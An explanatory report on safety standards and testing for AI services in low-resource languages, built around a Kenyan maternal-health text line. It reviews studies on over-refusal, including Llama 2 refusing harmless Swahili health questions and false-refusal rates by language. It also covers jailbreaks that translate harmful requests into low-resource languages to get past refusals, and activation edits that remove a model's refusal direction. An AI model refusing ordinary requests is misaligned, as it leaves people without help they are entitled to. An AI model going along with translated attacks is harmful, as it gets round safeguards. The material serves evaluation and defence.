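# Safety standards for AI in languages and regions that commercial labs neglect

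## Who builds and uses AI in languages and places that commercial labs neglect?

Most safety work on artificial intelligence concerns systems used in English and a few other widely published languages. Elsewhere, many people encounter AI through a charity's text-message line, a farming app or a government chatbot. These services usually run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text and answers in ordinary language. The companies that train these models, among them Google, Meta and OpenAI, earn little from speakers of Hausa or Chichewa and publish few safety tests in those languages. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Microsoft method for adding languages to existing models, reports that people speak over 7,000 languages but fewer than 100 have enough digital text to matter much in training. "Safety standards" here means the laws,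 technical specifications, promises and advice that bear on how much testing and supervision these AI services should have.

### One service, from base model to phone

PROMPTS is a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. Jacaranda Health, a charity based in Nairobi, runs it with governments and partner organisations in Kenya, Ghana, Tanzania and Nigeria. Women enrol at public health facilities, receive messages matched to their stage of pregnancy, and can text back any question from a basic phone. The service received more than 15,000 questions a day in 2026, according to the charity's competition entry on MIT Solve's *PROMPTS* page. A language model answers routine questions and passes riskier ones to nurses.

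The chain begins with the developer, which trains the base model. PROMPTS now runs on an adapted version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, which anyone may download, run and modify. Jacaranda's entry does not give the version, but Google's 2025 model card for Gemma 3, *gemma-3-270m*, shows what an adapter receives. Google trained the models on text in over 140 languages, but tested them for child safety, harmful content and bias with English prompts only. A question in Swahili can therefore be in a language that Google advertises but did not include in its safety tests.

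Meta, whose Llama models Jacaranda used earlier, is more explicit about the limit. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) states that the company had not safety-tuned Llama 3.1 for languages beyond the eight it supports. Anyone may fine-tune the model for another language by training it further on a smaller dataset, but they are then responsible for its safe use in that language. Llama 4, a later model, officially supports 12 languages, and Meta allows fine-tuning for others on similar licence terms.

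The adapter then modifies the base model for a language or task. To build its first Swahili model, UlizaLlama, Jacaranda continued training Llama 2 on about 321 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Swahili and gave it a Swahili vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. It then fine-tuned the model on instructions and replies in Swahili and English using LoRA, a technique that trains two small matrices instead of all the parameters. AWS (2025), the charity's cloud supplier, reported that Jacaranda used more than a million health questions and answers for a successor based on Llama 3.

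An organisation that adapts a model can change what it will discuss as well as the language it uses. The Ugandan company Crane AI Labs left dosage recommendations out of its offline tool for rural health workers as a safety measure, according to Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural Uganda*. An adapting organisation can also run tests in Swahili that the original developer did not. Jacaranda Health's *Model Card for UlizaLlama* describes testing mainly in Swahili and English, and tells anyone who deploys the model to do their own safety testing. Responsibility thus passes from Meta, the original developer, to Jacaranda and then to the next organisation, but neither document provides for funding to go with it.

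The deployer offers the system to users. In Kenya, the deployer is Jacaranda itself. In Kano, in northern Nigeria, eHealth Africa (2026) runs the local rollout in Hausa and English, with a first target of 25,000 mothers, while Jacaranda remains responsible for the platform and its AI. A deployer like eHealth Africa will rarely retrain the AI, but it can influence who enrols, when a nurse takes over and what happens after a mistake. It is also close to the users when something goes wrong.

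In 2025, Jacaranda's model answered about 70% of 10,000 to 12,000 daily questions on its own and sent the rest to about a dozen nurses, according to Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, an article for the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds the service. Jacaranda's director of technology told Hamilton that the model sorts questions by type and urgency with 90 to 93% accuracy. At that rate, it sorts between 700 and 1,200 questions a day wrongly. Some of those will be harmless questions sent to a nurse unnecessarily, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many are urgent questions that never reach one. *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* describes an automated auditor that Jacaranda built to keep checking the model's answers in live use.

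### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and few labelled datasets, however many people speak it. In a labelled dataset, people have marked the right answers, for instance by pairing each sentence with its translation. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes based on the number of labelled datasets in two large research catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, used as a stand-in for unlabelled text.

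| Class | Data available | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Fijian | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Swahili | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Much text, fair labelled data | Russian, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
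| 5 | Abundant in both | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The classes are still a common reference, but Zamir and colleagues point out that they predate modern language models, and the amount of web text in many languages has changed substantially since.

A newer measure of a language's resources is its share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train models. Developers seldom publish the exact mix of their training data, so researchers use this share as a proxy. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource from 0.1 to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Hindi, Arabic and Thai are medium-resource, while Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba are low-resource.

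Common Crawl's language percentages omit most of the world's languages, because the software that identifies each page's main language recognises only 160. Percentages also don't show how much text a language has, which is what someone adapting a model needs to know. Zamir and colleagues therefore count words in a cleaned web corpus. Below about 5 million words, they consider direct training infeasible and route the user's question through machine translation. Between 5 million and 2 billion, they train the model further on the language itself.

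Having many speakers does not guarantee that a language has much data on any of these measures. Icelandic has few speakers but a strong presence on the web, while Saraiki, a language of Pakistan with millions of speakers, has very little presence there.

### Language, distance and numbers

Language is only one reason people may end up with a poorly tested system. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant that runs entirely on the phones of nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, because clinical guidelines are long, connections drop and mobile data is expensive. Those difficulties would remain even if there were as much text in Swahili as in English.

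Working offline also limits what a model can do, because a phone can hold only a small one. On Global-MMLU-Lite, a multilingual knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%, Google reported 34.2% for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 75.1% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

Rural users are also more likely to need to speak than to type. Jacaranda has built a voice line in Swahili and Sheng, a Kenyan urban dialect, for women who read little. Fine-tuning cut its speech recogniser's word error rate from 89% to 15%, according to The Agency Fund's 2026 *Agency Fund Accelerator* update. The transcript that the language model receives still has about one error for every seven words.

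Some places have few specialists who could catch a bad answer. Alramamneh's *Technology in support of maternity* reported that Makueni County in southern Kenya had four gynaecologists in 2025. At the time, PROMPTS operated in 23 of Kenya's 47 counties, but not in the semi-arid north. Jacaranda, a charity that exists to reach neglected users, said the largely nomadic population there is hard to enrol and there are few facilities to refer women to. In Garissa, one of the northern counties, 31% of women made at least four hospital visits during pregnancy, compared with 66% nationally.

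Having few speakers is different from being endangered, having little text or lacking access to services. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) sorts 6,420 languages by number of speakers and by vitality, meaning how securely a community still uses and passes on its language. Many are endangered and have few speakers, but many others are small and stable. Māori has little text, but its speakers mostly live in a rich and well-connected country. A Hausa speaker in rural Kano belongs to a very large language community but may have neither a reliable connection nor a doctor nearby. Better training data would help both, but it would not bring a hospital closer to the Hausa speaker.

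### Why the market leaves a gap

To test a model in a new language, someone must write or translate prompts, pay fluent reviewers and often find experts in medicine or law who speak the language. A test of a thousand prompts takes about the same work whether the language has one million speakers or a hundred million. Testing pays for itself only when the number of users multiplied by the margin on each user exceeds the cost of the test. Small languages have few users. A language with tens of millions of speakers can also fail to cover the cost if it is spoken in poor countries, where the margin on each user is low.

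Higher running costs push *r* down further. Models split text into tokens and tend to use more of them for unfamiliar languages, so the same question takes more computing. Use in low-resource languages can cost up to five times as much as equivalent use in English, according to *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an article by staff of the UN Development Programme and the Korea AI Safety Institute.

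The formula is a simplification. *F* may be higher for a small language because qualified reviewers are scarce, and a company may test for its reputation even if testing brings in no revenue. Still, the formula suggests why Gemma 3 was trained on 140 languages but tested for safety in only one, because adding existing text takes little work, while each new test needs people.

When the company declines to pay *F*, someone with fewer users to spread it over has to pay instead. Suppose, for illustration, that a decent safety test in Hausa cost $50,000. Spread over the first 25,000 mothers in Kano, that is $2 each. Spread over the 3.8 million whom PROMPTS has reached in Kenya, it is little more than a cent. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* profile puts the total cost of PROMPTS at about $2.50 per mother, of which Kenyan counties pay a tenth and donors the rest. Hamilton puts it at 74 cents,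 perhaps because the two funders count different things. By either figure, the test would be a noticeable expense for a deployer entering a new language.

### Who does the work instead

Charities run several of the largest services. Digital Green's FarmerChat answers questions about crops, pests and livestock by voice, photo or text. It launched in October 2024, passed one million users in India in 2026, and works in five languages there, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. The charity says the service costs 33 rupees per farmer a year, compared with up to 3,300 for in-person advice. Agronomists and veterinarians regularly check its answers.

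Governments more often act as partners and distributors than as builders. In India, the charity Rocket Learning works with the state of Maharashtra, other government partners and OpenAI on a WhatsApp assistant for staff at public childcare centres. The assistant is intended to reach more than 400,000 workers, according to the Agency Fund. Some governments also back language technology directly. The news outlet Context describes a Nigerian government initiative alongside a small but growing number of African start-ups.

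Universities tend to work on a smaller scale and on languages that even charities neglect. Mbarara University of Science and Technology in Uganda has funding to adapt a model to answer questions about pregnancy and birth in Swahili, Luganda and Runyankore-Rukiga, according to Grand Challenges' *Dialogues of Delivery*.

Most of these figures come from the organisations themselves or their funders. They count different things, such as installed apps, enrolled mothers and workers whom a programme intends to reach, so they can't be compared directly. They also don't measure whether the advice is good.

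Commercial labs are also involved. Google's philanthropic arm helped to fund UlizaLlama, OpenAI helped to launch the Agency Fund's programme, and Microsoft researchers built the Chichewa and Māori models in *BYOL*. The labs supply base models and grants, but mostly do not provide routine safety testing in the languages in which others use those models.

### What "safe" and "standard" mean

Much of the research on AI safety across languages measures harmful compliance, where a model helps with a request it should refuse. This is a danger in any language, but it is probably not the main one for a service like PROMPTS, because most users want to know about bleeding, fever or feeding.

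The definition should therefore also include dangerous errors in ordinary advice. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026) audited a clinical decision aid in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, though nobody was trying to misuse the system. Failing to pass an urgent message to a nurse is the same kind of error.

False refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, is easier to overlook because it looks like caution. Jacaranda Health published three replies that Llama 2, a 2023 model, gave to harmless Swahili prompts. When asked what causes headaches, the model declined to use "offensive language or slurs". When asked for a story about a rabbit, it treated the request as an ethnic insult. Three examples chosen by the maker of a rival version can't show how often this happens, but they do show that the model refused because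 it had not understood the question. Meta describes a trade-off in which a model that blocks more harmful content also blocks more harmless content. A model that misreads the language can fail in both ways, refusing a worried mother's question while answering a request it should decline.

The word "standard" needs similar care, because people use it for rules of very different force:

- A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can enforce it.
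- A technical standard sets out requirements or test methods that a standards body has agreed. Following it is optional unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.
- A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, which rests largely on reputation.
- A guideline is advice. Meta's guide is one, although the licence that accompanies Llama is a contract and binds those who accept it.

If a woman in Kano receives a dangerous answer from an AI system, a law may give her somewhere to complain and someone who must respond, but she has no claim if the deployer only ignored a guideline.

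## How much less safe are models outside well-tested languages?

Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, often complied with harmful requests once they were translated into low-resource languages. The size of the gap today depends heavily on the model. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a regularly updated safety test, in English and across its four languages together. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2024, complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 61.5% in Yoruba and 92.0% in Tajik, according to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026).

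The two tests used different prompts and scoring methods, so their figures can't be compared directly. But a charity that needs a model it can download, modify and run cheaply may well use one more like Qwen2.5-14B than GPT-5.5.

Researchers also test the languages with the least data least often. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published up to June 2025. Of the safety datasets it covered, 89.7% included a language from class 5 of Joshi and colleagues' scale, the class with the most data, and 7.7% included one from class 0, the class with the least. Most current evidence therefore concerns languages with at least some text.

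### A joint test in ten languages

Government AI safety institutes and similar offices ran a joint test to develop a common method for comparing safety across languages. Singapore led it, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which covered two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The ten languages were English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

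A full set had 699 prompts in five harm categories: 251 jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions), 148 prompts about private information, and 100 each about intellectual property violations, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers checked the translations. Human reviewers then decided whether each response was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. An LLM judge graded the same responses, but the human verdict counted when the two differed.

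Mean acceptability was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. All languages were within about 10 to 15% of English, and even Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of text, lagged slightly. The 11.4-point difference between the models' averages was about as large as the difference between English and the weakest languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. A Kenyan deployer choosing between them would have a lot to gain from picking the right one, but the institutes did not disclose which model was which.

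Jailbreaks were the weakest category, especially outside English. At least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Both models did best on intellectual property in most languages. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the top score among several languages is partly luck. But the difference may still be real, since the English responses often began with a warning and then gave the information anyway.

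The LLM judge often missed this pattern and passed the response because of the warning. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. These disagreements are as large as the safety gap itself, so a fully automated test could have hidden the gap or created a false one.

The results also come from a single run per language. Earlier repeat runs, three in English and two in Japanese, gave consistent results, but nobody repeated the test in Kiswahili, Telugu or Farsi, where the models more often produced invented or meaningless text. A response had to be both relevant and safe to count as acceptable, so part of the shortfall in those languages may reflect poor language skills rather than harmful help. Most languages also had only a few reviewers. Vij and colleagues call their findings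 indicative, which seems right. They are good evidence that the gap was moderate for these two models, but weak evidence for the exact order of the languages.

### Twelve languages of South Asia

The institutes mostly translated existing prompts, some of which referred to Japanese people and places. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used 500 new prompts about South Asia, including 125 harmless ones, on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health misinformation. Native speakers translated the prompts from English into Hindi, Bengali, Odia, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Gujarati, Punjabi, Nepali and Urdu. Ten models produced 60,000 responses, and GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. People then labelled 3,000 of the responses, and their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

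50.5% of responses were safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. Hindi and Marathi had higher safe rates, with GPT-4o Mini above 60% in both. Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had more refusals and ambiguous answers. Safe rates varied by more than 17% across languages, but far more across models. Grok-3 gave safe responses 83.7% of the time and Llama 4 78.7%, compared with 12.9% for Mistral-7B v0.2 and 4.6% for Qwen1.5-7B, which are both small, older models.

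GPT-4o's instructions for labelling responses counted an appropriate refusal as safe but also offered "refusal" as a separate label, so the same behaviour could receive either. They also counted factual errors as unsafe. About half of Qwen1.5-7B's responses were unsafe in this broad sense, and most of the others were ambiguous or refusals, so its safe rate of 4.6% doesn't mean that it gave dangerous help 95% of the time.

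Some of the ambiguity may also come from the 200-token limit that Pattnayak and Chowdhuri set on each response. GPT-4o labelled at least one answer ambiguous because it was unfinished. If a model splits Odia into more tokens than Hindi, it will reach the limit sooner in Odia. This could make Odia look less safe than it is, though the paper does not measure this effect.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that only 12.8% of prompts received the same label from a given model in all twelve languages. They conclude that a change of language changes the safety judgement in nearly 90% of cases, but their measure counts a prompt as inconsistent if even one of the twelve labels differs. If each of the other eleven languages independently matched the first 83% of the time, all twelve would agree on only about 13% of prompts (0.83 to the eleventh power). The labels do vary, but a user who switches from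 Hindi to Tamil will see the judgement change less often than nine times in ten.

The results for harmless prompts are easier to interpret, and more relevant to a service like PROMPTS. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi (77 of 125). The next highest rate was 33.6%, for Qwen1.5-7B in Hindi. Llama 4, which did well overall, still refused 23.2% in Telugu. Hindi has more data than most of the other languages, so the amount of text available does not by itself explain false refusals.

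### Four languages of West Africa, and fourteen prompts

In January 2026, *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful requests each in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a Nigerian language with about 2 million speakers. Each request was paired with an English one with the same intent. The model refused about 90% of the English requests, compared with 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

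Faruna summarises the loss with a score called Refusal Centroid Drift, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate in the target language to the English rate. For Igala, this formula gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the published score is 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates. The published scores for the other three languages are also differences. The refusal rates are unaffected, but the published scores are not comparable with scores that follow the stated formula.

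The larger difficulty is the number of prompts. Hausa's 40% corresponds most closely to 6 refusals out of 14, or 42.9%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" rule. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of prompts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

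Gemini refused 6 of 14 such requests in Hausa, so its true refusal rate might be anywhere in a confidence interval from about 21% to 67%.

By the same calculation, if English had 13 refusals out of 14, its interval is about 69 to 99%. That is just above the interval for Hausa, so a drop from English is fairly credible. Yoruba, at 8 out of 14, has an interval of about 33 to 79%, and Igala, at 5 out of 14, has one of about 16 to 61%. Faruna argues that refusals decline as a language's online presence shrinks, but the intervals overlap too much to support that claim or a ranking of the four languages. Narrowing the Hausa result to about 5 points either way would take roughly 380 prompts.

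More prompts would not fix the other problems. The English requests were direct, while those in other languages were framed as stories, traditional medicine or historical research, so differences in refusal rates could come from the framing or the language. Faruna writes that Gemini also refuses framed requests at high rates in English, but gives no figures. The program that counted refusals mostly searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", so, as Faruna acknowledges, it would count a refusal in ordinary Yoruba as compliance.

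On *AIR-BENCH Live*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a safety score of 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages. The second figure includes the English prompts, so the other three languages must average about 0.49. This decline is also clear and is the largest among the 14 models tested, but it is smaller than any of the drops in LSR. The two tests differ in their prompts and scoring, so it is impossible to say how much of the remaining difference comes from the West African languages themselves.

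### When English is the weaker language

All these studies start from the expectation that models are safest in English. Welo Data (2025), which sells multilingual training data, tested ten models in 79 languages with 210,000 model-prompt pairs and reported that protection was strongest in English and weaker in low-resource languages. But there are too many exceptions to this pattern for them to be flukes.

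In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with a particular setting for how random its answers are. Each configuration responded to 3,150 harmful prompts ten times each, which produced 1.9 million responses in total. Twenty-two of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

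The 22 configurations are all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five, and they come from far fewer separate models. The difference was large for Grok, whose configurations gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was only about 3%, so its reversal matters little in practice. GPT models generally followed the expected pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

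Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safe in Bengali only because it had misunderstood the question, and found that accounting for misunderstandings changed its failure rate by less than one percentage point. The reversal also appeared on a second set of prompts, in 22 of 53 configurations, though not all in the same families. They don't know why it happens. The study also doesn't include Llama or Gemma, the families that Jacaranda has adapted for PROMPTS.

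To separate possible causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from exam design. A pupil's result on an exam question depends on the pupil's ability and the difficulty of the question. Here, the "pupil" is a model and the "question" a harmful prompt. Four parameters do most of the work:

- *θ* (theta) is how robust the model is in general, whatever the language.
- *β* (beta) is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
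- *γ* (gamma) is how much harder a language makes prompts in general.
- *τ* (tau) is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, after allowing for the other three.

In simplified form, the probability of a safe response rises with *θ* − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*) along a standard S-shaped curve. The full version also adjusts for models that are unusually strong or weak in a particular language, and for prompts that separate safe models from unsafe ones especially well.

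A raw success rate doesn't show whether a language makes every prompt harder or only some of them. Suppose a model's robustness exceeds the difficulty of every English prompt by 2 units, so it responds safely 88% of the time. If a second language adds 0.5 to the difficulty of every prompt, the safe rate falls to 82%. The rate is also 82% if the language instead makes only 17 in every 100 prompts harder, each by 2 units, perhaps because of bad translations. The first case suggests that the model is generally weaker in the language and might need more safety training. In the second, someone should check the harder prompts before retraining the model.

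Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme values of *τ*, although translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation overall. They also found that 45 of the 315 original prompts were harmless or mostly harmless. A model that refuses these prompts looks safer on a raw count, but it may only be unhelpful.

### Model, harm and method of scoring

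Safety varies greatly among recent open-weight models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, October 2026) tested eight of them with translated versions of two sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench in 60 languages and WildGuard in 44, and also measured false refusals. The table gives the percentages for six of the models, and lower is better throughout.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated | False refusals (HarmBench) |
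|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 5.3 |

Olmo's results are the clearest warning against testing only in English. It complied with none of the 200 English HarmBench prompts, but with 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B complied less often with the translated prompts than with the English ones. Gemma's gap between English and translated prompts appears to reverse between the two prompt sets, but this may be chance. It failed on 13 of the 200 English HarmBench prompts, which gives a Wilson interval of about 4 to 11%, and its translated rate falls within that range.

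An average across 60 languages can hide a very bad result in one of them. If every language had the same number of prompts, Qwen3.5-27B's failure rate in any one language could be at most about 24%, and only if all its failures fell in that language. That is well below the smaller and older Qwen2.5-14B's compliance rates of 61.5% in Yoruba and 92.0% in Tajik.

Even models from the same developer can differ in whether they are less safe in English or in other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama-3.1-8B, also with HarmBench prompts. The model gave no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts, but gave 35 unsafe responses (9.3%) to 375 prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The difference ran in the opposite direction for the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

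The type of harm also matters, though probably less. In the joint test, the same model could perform well on intellectual property and fail on half the jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues found that the prompts with the largest language-specific gaps concerned physical matters such as theft and weapons more often than abstract ones such as discrimination. After allowing for the general effect of the language, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. So even where a model's overall rate is similar in Swahili and English, it may fail on different prompts.

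None of these tests measures dangerous errors in answers to ordinary health questions, which need not follow the same pattern.

Measured attack success rates can depend heavily on the scoring method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested three models on 50 harmful requests translated into low-resource languages, then scored the same 150 responses in several ways. One method counted 96.0% as successful attacks, a second 62.7% and a third 2.7%. Translation ranked first among eight kinds of attack under the first two methods and last under the third. Of the 50 responses from one model, Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but gives no harmful help.

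The highest and lowest of those scores differ by 93 points. Switching from English to Tajik changed Qwen2.5-14B's compliance rate by 87 points, a figure that also came from an automated classifier. That is not a reason to dismiss the Tajik result, but someone who reads Tajik should check the responses before a deployer relies on the result.

Researchers can also get a misleading rate by dividing a correct count by the wrong total. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, separates harmful responses as a share of all prompts from harmful responses as a share of prompts the model did not refuse. Both figures are correct, but a headline will usually give only one. If a model refuses 80 out of 100 prompts and gives harmful answers to 10 of the other 20, the first figure is 10% and the second is 50%.

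A single safety score can also miss false refusals. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes a model that refused harmful requests about equally often in every language, but wrongly refused harmless ones 6.4% of the time in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% of the time in eleven other languages. A test of harmful requests alone would show almost no language gap for that model. Neuwinger and colleagues' false-refusal figures should be treated with some caution, because their human reviewers agreed that a supposedly harmless prompt was harmless only 65% of the time.

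For AI agents, which take actions as well as answering, results also depend on which step the tester measures. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested ten models in seven languages and recorded how often each agreed to use a web retrieval tool in response to a harmful request. The average rate was 46.9% for requests in English and 67.4% for requests in other languages, and every model's rate was higher outside English. A test that graded only the final answer would miss cases where the model fetched the page but then failed to write anything usable.

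On this evidence, choice of model affects safety more than anything else a deployer can choose. The best recent models show little or no gap on these tests, while some older or smaller open-weight models lose most of their protection in certain languages. The type of harm also affects where failures occur. But scoring errors can be larger than either effect, so a low failure rate in Hausa or Odia is weak evidence of safety until fluent speakers have checked a sample of the responses.

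## Why does safety training in English not fully carry over?

Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, refused 89.5% of harmful requests in English but only 4.4% of the same requests in Amharic. They argue that such models often detect that a request is harmful but do not act on it. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem starts earlier, because pretraining includes too little text in the language for later safety training to work.

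The difference matters to a team with little money. If the model can detect harm in a prompt, a few dozen labelled prompts may be enough to make it refuse more reliably, but if it handles the language poorly, the team needs much more text or a different base model.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. It picks up grammar, facts and some ability to carry out tasks, but does not learn to decline them consistently. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 at this stage. Among relevant answers, 77.4% were harmful in five high-resource languages and 80.4% in five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh, a form of Mongolian). The shortage of text affected relevance instead, with only 24.8% of answers relevant in the low-resource languages, compared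 with 33.0% in the high-resource ones.

Next, the developer fine-tunes the model on prompts paired with good answers, including refusals. Few such pairs exist in Hausa, so a developer must translate English ones or hope that the English examples carry over. Shen and colleagues translated one set into all ten languages. The harmful rate fell by 20 points in the high-resource languages, to 57.4%, but only about half as much in the low-resource ones, by 9.8 points to 70.6%.

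The last step is preference training. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these comparisons to give the better answer a higher score. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

−log σ(*R*(better answer) − *R*(worse answer))

*R* is the score, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the better answer scores well above the worse one. In the next step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

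Preference training may fail to cover a language because there are no human comparisons in it, or because the reward model is too weak in that language to score answers reliably. If a reward model picks the better of two answers only half the time, it does no better than chance, and its scores can't train a model to refuse harmful requests.

Meta's own chat version of Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, had a harmful rate of 35.6% in the high-resource languages and 57.0% in the low-resource ones. The gap was 3 points before safety training and 21 points after. Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered.

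### Registering harm without refusing

To find out what happens inside a model, Aziz and colleagues looked at its activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. They took the activations at the last token of each prompt and averaged them separately over harmful prompts (*μ*<sub>H</sub>) and harmless ones (*μ*<sub>N</sub>). The harmfulness direction is the difference between the two averages, divided by its own length:

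*v* = (*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>N</sub>) ÷ ‖*μ*<sub>H</sub> − *μ*<sub>N</sub>‖

Aziz and colleagues computed a direction *v* in the model's activations from ten high-resource languages, then used it to score the harmfulness of prompts in thirteen other languages. A prompt's score is how far its activations lie along *v*.

They used AUC, short for "area under the curve", to measure how well the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 5. In English, harmful prompts score 7 and harmless ones 2. In Khmer, they score 4 and 1. The AUC is 1 in both languages, but the model refuses harmful prompts only in English.

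The results looked much like this example. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each model refused.

| Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 high-resource | 85.6 | 94.5 | 83.5 | 87.9 |
| 7 medium-resource | 74.4 | 92.5 | 69.8 | 78.9 |
| 6 low-resource | 28.8 | 70.3 | 32.5 | 43.9 |

Refusals fell by half from the top row to the bottom, but AUC stayed above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in the weakest. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones, although their scores had shifted down.

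Aziz and colleagues also changed the activations directly, which showed that the direction affects refusal as well as predicting it. When they removed the direction, Qwen refused almost no harmful prompts in high-resource languages, and the other two models refused fewer than 15%. When they added it, many refusals returned in low-resource languages, though this required adding more of it.

The harmful prompts in the test came from collections of attacks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so some of the separation between them may reflect subject matter rather than harmfulness. A harder test would include harmless questions on dangerous subjects, such as how much of a medicine is too much, which a service like PROMPTS has to handle.

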